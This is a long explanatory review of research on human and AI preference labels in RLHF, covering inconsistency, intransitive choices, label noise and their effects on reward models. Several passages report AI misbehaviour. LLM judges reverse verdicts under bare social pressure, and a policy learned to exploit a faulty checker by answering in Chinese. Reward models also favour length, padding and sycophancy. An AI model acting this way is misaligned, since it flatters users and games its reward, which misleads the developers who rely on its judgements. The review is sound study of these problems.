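If annotators can't keep track of their own choices, a developer might replace them with an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answers. Wu tested 15 models from eight developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers from the Anthropic dataset and gave its reasons. After each choice, Wu told the model it had chosen the other answer, congratulated it, and asked what made that answer stronger.

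Nine of the models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions, but Wu describes one that it accepted. The model had called answer A unhelpful and repetitive, yet when told it had preferred A, it described A as focused and clear.

Most of these models look far more reliable than the people, but their task was much easier because the whole conversation was still in their input, including both answers, their own choice and their reasons. A comparable test for people would leave all of that on the screen and then tell them they had chosen the other answer, and it seems very unlikely that 91% of them would agree.

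Wu therefore tested a version in which the model first gave only its choice, without the reasons that could help it notice a swap. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though it could still see its original choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. This may be true of the models that got worse, but six others still caught nearly every false attribution without their reasons, and one model did better without them. Wu suggests that the robust models reread the original answers.

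Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the message correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said the other was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error mixed pressure with false attribution for the other two.

Giving in to this pressure differs from failing to notice a swap, because the message reminded the model of its real choice. The model could also reasonably treat the user's opinion as information about which answer is more helpful to that user. But the message offered no argument, and an evaluator that reverses almost any verdict on request provides little independent evidence. Many projects ask the judge for one verdict per pair and never reply, so this kind of pressure doesn't arise. The risk is greater when people discuss verdicts with the judge,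 or when the instructions reveal which answer the developer hopes will win.

Wu reports that models were more likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. But Wu classified preferences as strong if they matched the dataset's label and weak if they didn't, without measuring their strength. Wu's participants matched those labels only 56.1% of the time, so a mismatch is poor evidence that the model was unsure.

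### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

AI judges tend to repeat their scores when nothing changes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. By contrast, some people in PRISM gave very different scores to identical answers.

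Nine human annotators scored the same 300 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. The AI judges' scores had correlations of only 0.275 (LLaMA) and 0.340 (Qwen) with the human average. LLaMA also scored answers 23 points too high on average. It was the worse judge of the two, even though it was more stable by the usual standard of test-retest agreement.

This is weak evidence about judges in general. Both models are small by current standards, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that makes many obvious mistakes. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that good and bad answers were easy to tell apart. Stronger judges would surely do better, but a repeat test can't detect a mistake that a judge or annotator makes every time.

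A repeat test also leaves the instructions and the surrounding task unchanged. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task across more than 1.2 million choices by five models. They studied the models' own preferences, such as which of two countries has better "vibes", not their judgments of other models' answers. Each model chose either with no particular task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

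When the researchers compared the models' choices between countries in two of these settings, they found a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons. Changing the task had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question. The models still ranked different kinds of outcome in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. For the main test, the researchers kept only the choices that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options, which were about 80% of the trials.

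Some of this variation may be appropriate. A model writing a video script has to speak for the presenter, who may want a livelier opinion than a news editor would. Annotators may likewise choose differently as users than as teachers. Stability under paraphrasing doesn't guarantee stability when the task changes, so developers should test a judge inside the exact prompt it will use.

The available answers can also affect how closely a model's stated preferences match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed as their own in the abstract with the values they acted on in moral dilemmas. When LLaMA-3.1-405B had to choose one of two values in the abstract questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When it could also answer "equal preference"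 or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

Most models used the new options heavily. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons produced no preference for either value. When the researchers offered the same options in the dilemmas, many models declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues think too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, so the fall doesn't show that the models' values and actions conflict.

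Many of the models' forced choices had therefore been cases in which they would otherwise have expressed no preference. If the same is true when models judge answers, a judge that must pick A or B will produce a label even when it would otherwise have answered "depends". The usual settings for judging remove most of the randomness from a model's output, so the judge will probably produce the same label if the comparison is repeated.

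## Can one score per answer represent what annotators prefer?

An annotator can repeat every choice for years, whatever the wording or the order of the answers, and still have preferences that an ordinary reward model can't represent. The difficulty is that the model gives each answer a single number. Take three answers to the same prompt, each scored from 1 to 3 on three qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
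|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The annotator always picks the answer that wins on two of the three qualities. B is briefer and warmer than A, so B beats A. C is more accurate and warmer than B, so C beats B. But A is more accurate and briefer than C, so A beats C.

No three scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. If the project collects each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, which predicts a 50% chance for choices that are certain. Uneven data can be worse. If the project only compares A with B and B with C, the reward model will score C highest and A lowest. It will then predict with high probability that C beats A, when A always beats C.

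*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that a majority vote over just three noisy qualities can generate cycles of any length and strength.

A developer who wants to predict this annotator's choices needs to represent the rule the annotator actually uses, even if that rule is arguably a mistake. The annotator would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, much like the students whom an experimenter talked out of their prices for bets. The rule also ignores how much an answer wins by. Each answer's scores add up to 6, so someone who added them would be indifferent between the answers, and giving all three the same overall score would describe that person's preferences well.

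### Looking for cycles

Preferences that fit one ordering, without cycles like this one, are called transitive. The Bradley-Terry model requires strong stochastic transitivity, a version of this condition for choices that vary. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the choices break the condition even though there is no cycle.

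Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but there is little direct evidence of cycles in preferences between texts. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose a training method that can handle cycles, but say only that researchers have long studied whether people have non-transitive preferences. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on cycles they constructed from ratings of answers, rather than cycles observed in people's choices.

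Some evidence comes from a dataset of 4,030 jokes, in which five people judged each of about 28,000 pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that one can get from any joke to any other, and back again, by following judgments that one joke was funnier than the next, so the pooled judgments contain cycles. But each judgment in a cycle may come from a different person, and a single careless label can complete one. None of these works measures how often one annotator's judgments of chatbot answers form a cycle.

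AI judges produce cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples, or in 50% of those where it had already put A above B and B above C. Random error could explain the reported rates.

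Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error alone could explain the cycles in language models' choices. They had seven models compare every pair among 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task used four wordings and both presentation orders. They measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this shortfall with that of choices simulated from a single ranking plus noise. They adapted the test from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which splits a set of preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

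In nearly every case, the models fell short by more than a single noisy ranking would predict, even within each wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. With wording and order fixed, the average excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model judging cities to about 9 for another judging whom to sacrifice.

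Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model holds several consistent rankings and follows one of them on each occasion. A statistical model with several rankings generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as one with a single ranking. But the cycles also appeared in questions with correct answers, so they don't have to come from competing values. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple rankings from errors correlated across comparisons.

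### Replacing the score

A model that takes two answers together and predicts the winner can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because it doesn't have to place all the answers on one scale. However, comparing every pair takes more computation. Best-of-N selection with 64 answers requires 64 scores from an ordinary reward model, but 2,016 predictions if every pair is compared. The prediction can also change with the order of the two answers, even if the developer shuffled the order during training.

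Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each answer $i$ has two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the log-odds that it beats answer $j$ are

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

If $v$ is 1 for every answer, the right side becomes $u_i - u_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers instead lie around a circle, they can form a loop in which each beats the next. With three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2, each would beat the next 97% of the time. Swapping two answers only reverses the sign, so their order can't affect the predicted preference. The developer still runs the language model only once per answer, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

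Without a single score, however, no answer is the best one to train towards. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy $\pi^*$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, and such a policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each achieves this, while always giving the same answer does not, because another answer beats it.

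Training becomes a contest between two policies. Many algorithms for such games converge only when one averages all past versions of the policy, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges without this averaging in a simplified setting. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) removes the nested optimisation that earlier methods relied on. The model also now answers partly at random, and it isn't obvious that an annotator with cyclic preferences would want that.

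### Three consistent people, one inconsistent crowd

The table at the start can also describe three annotators who each care about only one quality. The first ranks the answers by accuracy (A, C, B), the second by brevity (B, A, C), and the third by warmth (C, B, A). Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three annotators prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. A reward model trained on their pooled labels therefore has the same cycle in its training data as before, although no annotator has cyclic preferences.

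Munos and colleagues use a similar case to argue for the Nash approach. Suppose 34% of annotators are in the accuracy group and 33% are in each of the others. The reward model will score A slightly higher than the rest, and a policy trained only to maximise that score will always give A. The Nash policy gives A 34% of the time, B 34% and C 32%, and these shares change only slightly if the groups change size.

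Munos and colleagues consider this better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. It is fairer between the groups, since people who value warmth no longer always get their least favourite answer. But overall, people still get their favourite only about a third of the time, the same as when the model always gives A. Raising that share would require information about who is asking.

### A mild majority and a desperate minority

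Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". It could be who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what day it was. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and slightly prefer an answer without this information, while the other 20% badly need it:

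| Answer | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. The reward model scores leaving it out 1.4 higher, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of leaving it out by about a million. The labels record which answer each person prefers but not by how much. If the grant information were worth 2 to low-income users instead of 10, leaving it out would have the higher average value, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

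The reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although most annotators prefer X to Y, and it would reverse that order if Z weren't in the data.

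Average value may not always be the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the scores still rank answers by average value. Ordinary wavering may fit that description, but the grant example doesn't, because the variation is much larger for the answer that mentions the grant.

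Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic data in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. The figure was 52.4% with helpfulness labels alone and 25.1% with both sets combined. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, but accuracy at predicting helpfulness labels was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The conflict in the labels came from the instructions, so all of these annotators could have had stable preferences.

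### How often annotators diverge

Annotators often disagree in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone reported at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while differences in length contributed to 38% and 44%. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

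Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotator error. Their evidence shows that many disagreements involve two defensible answers, but not that the tastes are stable. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and people who waver about how much detail they want would also split over the necklace answers.

Reward models are poor at recognising these divided pairs. A model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favour one answer in a divided pair almost as strongly as an answer that everyone prefers.

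Which answer is preferred may also depend on who the annotators are. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair of answers, and its creators assumed that annotators within each group don't vary. But *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

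That figure is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, picks the better-scored answer 82% of the time. Ignoring ties, two unanimous pairs of annotators would then choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Better evidence is that three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. This suggests the groups differ in what they prefer or in how reliably they report it.

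Both groups' labels nevertheless produced the same ranking of the six language models in the dataset. Jha shows that this was partly luck, since two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter the order of a six-model ranking 28% of the time and a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Reward models learn from individual labels, so a stable ranking of language models is even less reason to trust a reward model trained on those labels.

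### What a split vote can mean

As with the headache answers, 73% of labels could favour answer A because annotators waver or because they are split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Some may also have no preference and be guessing because the interface requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the overall lean towards A is all we can learn from anonymous labels. The table shows four groups of annotators who would produce identical data if each annotator labelled the pair once.

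| The annotators | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person reverses on a repeat | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lean towards A and pick it 73% of the time | 73% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 73% always pick A, 27% always pick B | 73% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 46% always pick A, 54% have no preference and guess | 73% | 39% | 27% | 54% |
| All favour A on 46% of occasions and guess on the rest | 73% | 39% | 39% | 54% |

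More labels of the same kind don't help, because the first two columns would stay the same. The third column requires repeated labels from the same person, and the fourth requires a "no preference" option. To measure how much of the disagreement is persistent, subtract the rate at which one person reverses their choice from the rate at which different people disagree. The difference is 39 points for the firm camps and zero when everyone wavers in the same way.

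A developer might respond to each case differently, by averaging out the wavering, training separate models for the firm camps, and collecting better information where people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can reliably determine which of these responses is right. They tested their methods only on simulated data, and they assume that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer. If those people tend to pick the longer answer, even the overall lean towards A will be misleading.

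Asking each person to rank three or more answers can also help, according to a result that Raheja and Pochhi credit to Qin and colleagues. In the earlier example, pooled pairwise comparisons show only a cycle, but complete rankings would show that one person orders the answers by accuracy, another by brevity and another by warmth.

### One word, several criteria

Those three annotators may not disagree about what they value. Perhaps the instructions asked which answer was more helpful, and one took this to mean informative, another easy to act on, and another emotionally supportive. Consistency checks can't detect this problem, called measurement non-invariance, because each annotator's reading stays the same. In Saravanan and colleagues' analysis, the three would look like distinct groups with persistent preferences.

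Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or using a method from educational testing called differential item functioning analysis. The method looks for people who answer most questions alike but differ by group on a particular one, which suggests that the groups read that question differently. A simpler experiment would be to replace "helpful" with a precise definition. If the disagreement disappears, the annotators had probably been answering different questions, and the developer should fix the instructions. If they apply the same definition and still say they want different answers for themselves, the case for training a model that adapts to each of them is stronger.

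## What do unstable labels do to a reward model?

Most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair of answers, so a developer can't tell which labels the annotator would reverse next week. The reward model therefore learns from all of them alike. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, but even more on whether the errors favour a particular kind of answer.

### Errors that cancel out

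Suppose that 90% of annotators really prefer answer A to answer B, but that everyone records the opposite of their preference 20% of the time. That is about the flip rate that the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply if all pairs are alike. A wins 0.9 × 0.8 of the comparisons thanks to people who prefer it and another 0.1 × 0.2 thanks to people who don't, or 74% in all. With a flip rate of $e$, a true share $p$ appears in the data as

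$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

A reward model is trained so that the gap between two answers' scores matches the log-odds of the labels. If random flips lower the share of labels favoring answer A from 90% to 74%, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap shrinks by about half, but A still scores higher. With enough labels, random flips don't change which answer scores higher if the flip rate is below 50% and the same for every pair.

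| Flip rate | Fitted gap when 60% prefer A | When 75% do | When 90% do | When 99% do | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 6.3× |

A's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$, while the sampling error for a given number of labels stays about the same. To be equally sure whether A is ahead, a project needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, as shown in the last column.

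These extra labels can come from different pairs. As Sun and colleagues point out, RLHF datasets often compare each answer only once, so $N$ answers have only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate every score separately. A reward model can still estimate scores by learning from features that many answers share, such as tone or detail. Random errors on one pair can then cancel out random errors on similar pairs.

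In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much label noise reward models tolerate. They randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper concludes that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are reversed, which is more reassuring than these figures. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps nine-tenths of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

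Their results do match the derivation in another way. As they reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset this made the probabilities more accurate. With 30% of labels reversed, the average mismatch between predicted and actual rates fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Average accuracy was 80.4% after the researchers replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones, 72.2% after they replaced three quarters, and 53.2% after they replaced all of them. Accuracy fell more on harder comparisons. In the category of difficult chat questions, it dropped from 67.8% with a quarter of the labels random to 54.8% with three quarters. The model trained only on random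 labels was still right on 66.8% of the reasoning comparisons, so accuracy in a single category can be misleading.

### When some pairs flip more than others

The reassuring part of the derivation depends on every pair having the same flip rate, and real flip rates surely vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise is pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels. It also argues that errors depend on the pair, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

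Uneven label flips can reverse a ranking even if the majority label is still correct for every compared pair. Suppose that X is better than Y by 1 and Z is better than Y by 2, so Z is the best. Annotators always label X against Y correctly, but they find Z harder to judge and flip 30% of their labels when comparing it with Y. Z now appears to lead Y by only 0.63, while X still leads Y by 1. If nobody compares X with Z directly, the reward model will rank X first. A uniform 30% flip rate would have shrunk both gaps and left Z ahead.

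*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flips whose probability depended on features of the pair, including length. The performance of direct preference optimisation and a related method, SimPO, fell rapidly as the flip rate rose. This looks worse than the results of Shen and colleagues, but the two experiments used different methods to select flips and train models, so we can't say which difference matters more.

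### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose that the shorter of two answers is better by 0.5, but that length alone adds 1 to the longer answer's appeal. The longer answer then leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of the comparisons. Increasing the number of labels from a hundred to a million would give a much more precise estimate of that 62%, so the reward model would more reliably rank the worse answer higher.

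A much smaller influence can matter if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for shifts in annotators' states, and gives the example of a shift that raises the chance of choosing one answer from 50% to 53%. The reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by 0.12, which nobody would notice on a single pair. But if the shift favours the same kind of answer across a whole class of prompts, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving that kind of answer by 3.3, so a language model that gave it half the time would now give it 77% of the time. The 53% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured a shift of that size in a real project.

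Some consistent errors do little or no harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training in which a program or an AI judge, rather than an annotator, decides whether an answer is right. It concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the policy can't turn them into reward. An annotator's habit of picking the left-hand answer is an error of this kind if the project randomises the sides, because a language model can't control where its answer appears. But a model can exploit a preference for longer answers by writing longer ones.

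If a policy can exploit an error in the reward, training tends to teach it to do so. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English. It also covers work in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. If an 81%-accurate judge made mistakes at random, we would expect the policy to improve more slowly rather than get worse.

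Length is the best-documented bias of this kind. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that in three settings RLHF raised the reward largely by making answers longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained without it. The paper traces the problem mainly to reward models, which easily learn length biases from the preference data. Annotators may have had good reasons to favour many of the longer answers, but a reward model that has learned to score answers higher for being longer will also score them higher for padding.

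*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five newer reward models still have biases towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when the users are wrong). It also found that the models favour answers based on their position, and favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu also ran an experiment that changed the labels themselves, unlike the one with swapped justifications. It used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which the participants' conversations came, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the training set, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), with five runs per condition for DeBERTa and three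 for Gemma.

Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher, and the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's. A curve fitted to DeBERTa's average margins fell to half its starting value at 16.3% corruption, and Gemma's fell to half at 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but by 17.4 points, to chance, at 50%.

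Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged while the reward signal halves. That is fair for DeBERTa at 10% or 20%, but at 30% the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, which a careful developer might well notice.

The shrinkage in the derivation roughly predicts the halved margins in both models. Before any labels were corrupted, DeBERTa was right about 67% of the time. If its probabilities are accurate, that corresponds to a typical gap of 0.7, which should halve when about 24% of labels flip. DeBERTa's margins halved at a lower noise level than this, and Gemma's at a higher one. If a reward model fitted the noisy probabilities exactly, its margins would halve by the time 25% of labels flipped. But training rarely gives an exact fit, and Wu trained no models between 30% and 50% noise, so Gemma's figure comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Wu's suggestion that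 larger models tolerate more noise is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which also differ in architecture and learning rate.

HH-RLHF had noise in it before Wu added any. Wu estimates this noise at 10–15%, because the dataset's creators agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time, but the agreement formula for two equally unreliable labellers gives about 25%. This hardly affects the comparison, because the shrinkage factors multiply. If existing flips have already halved a small gap, reversing another 10% of labels still reduces what is left by a fifth.

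A halved margin makes no difference to best-of-N selection, because if every score is half as large, the same answer still scores highest. It matters more in the last step of RLHF, where the developer weighs reward against drift from the original model. If $\beta$, the weight on drift, is 0.1, halving a reward gap of 1 means that training multiplies the better answer's odds by about 150 instead of about 22,000. The developer could undo most of this by halving $\beta$.

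A lower $\beta$ can't restore the difference between a poor answer and a terrible one. In the table, the gap when 99% of annotators prefer A is about 11 times the gap when 60% do. With a flip rate of 20%, it is less than 6 times as large. Random labels therefore don't change the order of these answers, but they make the worst mistakes look less exceptional, which might matter a lot to a developer who cares mostly about rare disasters.

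Wu also found signs that the order had changed. DeBERTa models trained with 10% corruption ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. That share rose to 20% at 30% corruption and 44% at 50%. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, since two reward models trained on clean labels will also disagree about close pairs. Confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test set to almost none at 50% corruption, while confident mistakes did not become more common, so the models had become unsure rather than learned the opposite preferences.

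Accuracy is still a useful check on a reward model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tested how well several measures of a reward model predicted how much people liked the language model trained with it, and accuracy was the best predictor. Both findings can be true, because accuracy can separate a good reward model from a poor one even if a drop of 0.9 points is too small to cause concern.

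### Noise and the pull of length

Random flips might also indirectly produce a systematic bias toward features that are easy to detect, such as length, over harder ones, such as tact or correctness. If noise multiplies the number of labels needed to learn each feature, a fixed dataset may still be large enough for a reward model to learn about length but too small for it to learn about tact.

Wu reports that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels reversed, and to 0.29 with 30%.

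Wu's claim about 50% corruption is less well supported. The main text reports that the correlation with length grows from 0.16 to 0.39, and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length. But it compares a Pearson correlation (0.16), which uses the scores themselves, with a Spearman correlation (0.39), which uses only their ranks. The appendix gives the Pearson correlation at 50% as 0.15, slightly below the clean model's. Measured by Pearson correlation throughout, the link with length grows up to 30% corruption, then returns to about the clean model's level at 50%.

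Wu attributes the low Pearson correlation to the scores being compressed towards zero. That can't be the whole reason, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. A preference for length is also odd in a model trained on coin-flip labels, which favour long and short answers equally. Any link with length should come from the model's starting point or from luck, and could as easily run the other way. The figures for 10% to 30% are more relevant to real annotation, since few people think that annotators do no better than chance.

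### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To test whether corrupted reward models lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, then graded the selected answers with the clean reward model. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, and the gain shrank as corruption increased. At 50% corruption, selecting with the reward model was effectively no better than picking at random.

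The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which answer is better. The clean model was also the grader, so the grades measure agreement with it more than they measure quality, and this is part of why its own picks got the best grades. If it scores long answers too highly, it would give a corrupted model a lower grade for picking a shorter and better answer. Human judgements of the selected answers would have been a better test.

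The more answers each reward model had to choose from, the higher it scored the one it picked, and this was true even of the model trained on noise. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It happens with any scoring rule. For example, the highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer therefore learns nothing about quality from a rising reward.

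A more serious version of this problem is overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls and then falls. A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so choosing the answers it scores highest also favours those it overrates. If its errors are random and unrelated to quality, strong selection usually still improves the answers, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls when the errors favour worse answers. In the example, the longer answer wins because its score is 0.5 too high, so optimising for the score leads to more padding.

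In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), single reward models showed overoptimisation with 25% label noise, both in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning. Combining several reward models kept performance near its best even over 10,000 training steps, and the benefit held up at 35% noise. Combining models should help most where they make different mistakes. If the labels favour length, it should help less, because every model will have learned that preference from the same data.

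### Reversing the close pairs

Annotators probably waver most when two answers are about equally good, so corrupting labels at random may be the wrong test. Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest reward margins (the "hard swap") and, separately, on the 30% with the highest (the "easy swap"). The hard swap nearly destroyed the reward signal in both kinds of model. After it, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, close to the 44% produced by pure noise, compared with 23% after the easy swap. Wu concludes that corrupting ambiguous pairs, where choice blindness is most likely, does far more damage than corrupting the same number of clear ones.

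Reversing every close pair distorts the labels much more than wavering annotators do. An annotator with no preference guesses, and about half of those guesses match the original label. If annotators guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, only about 15% of all labels would be reversed, and at random. When two answers are equally good, guessing does not harm the fit, because the correct difference in reward is zero.

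The result is also the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If 55% of annotators prefer A, reversing the labels turns 55% into 45%. If 95% prefer A, it turns 95% into 5%, which ought to mislead the reward model far more. Wu attributes the result to close pairs driving most of the learning. That is true while the labels are intact, since the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size of 0.5 for a pair with equal scores and only 0.05 for a pair already 3 points apart. But reversing the label on the second pair raises its gradient to 0.95.

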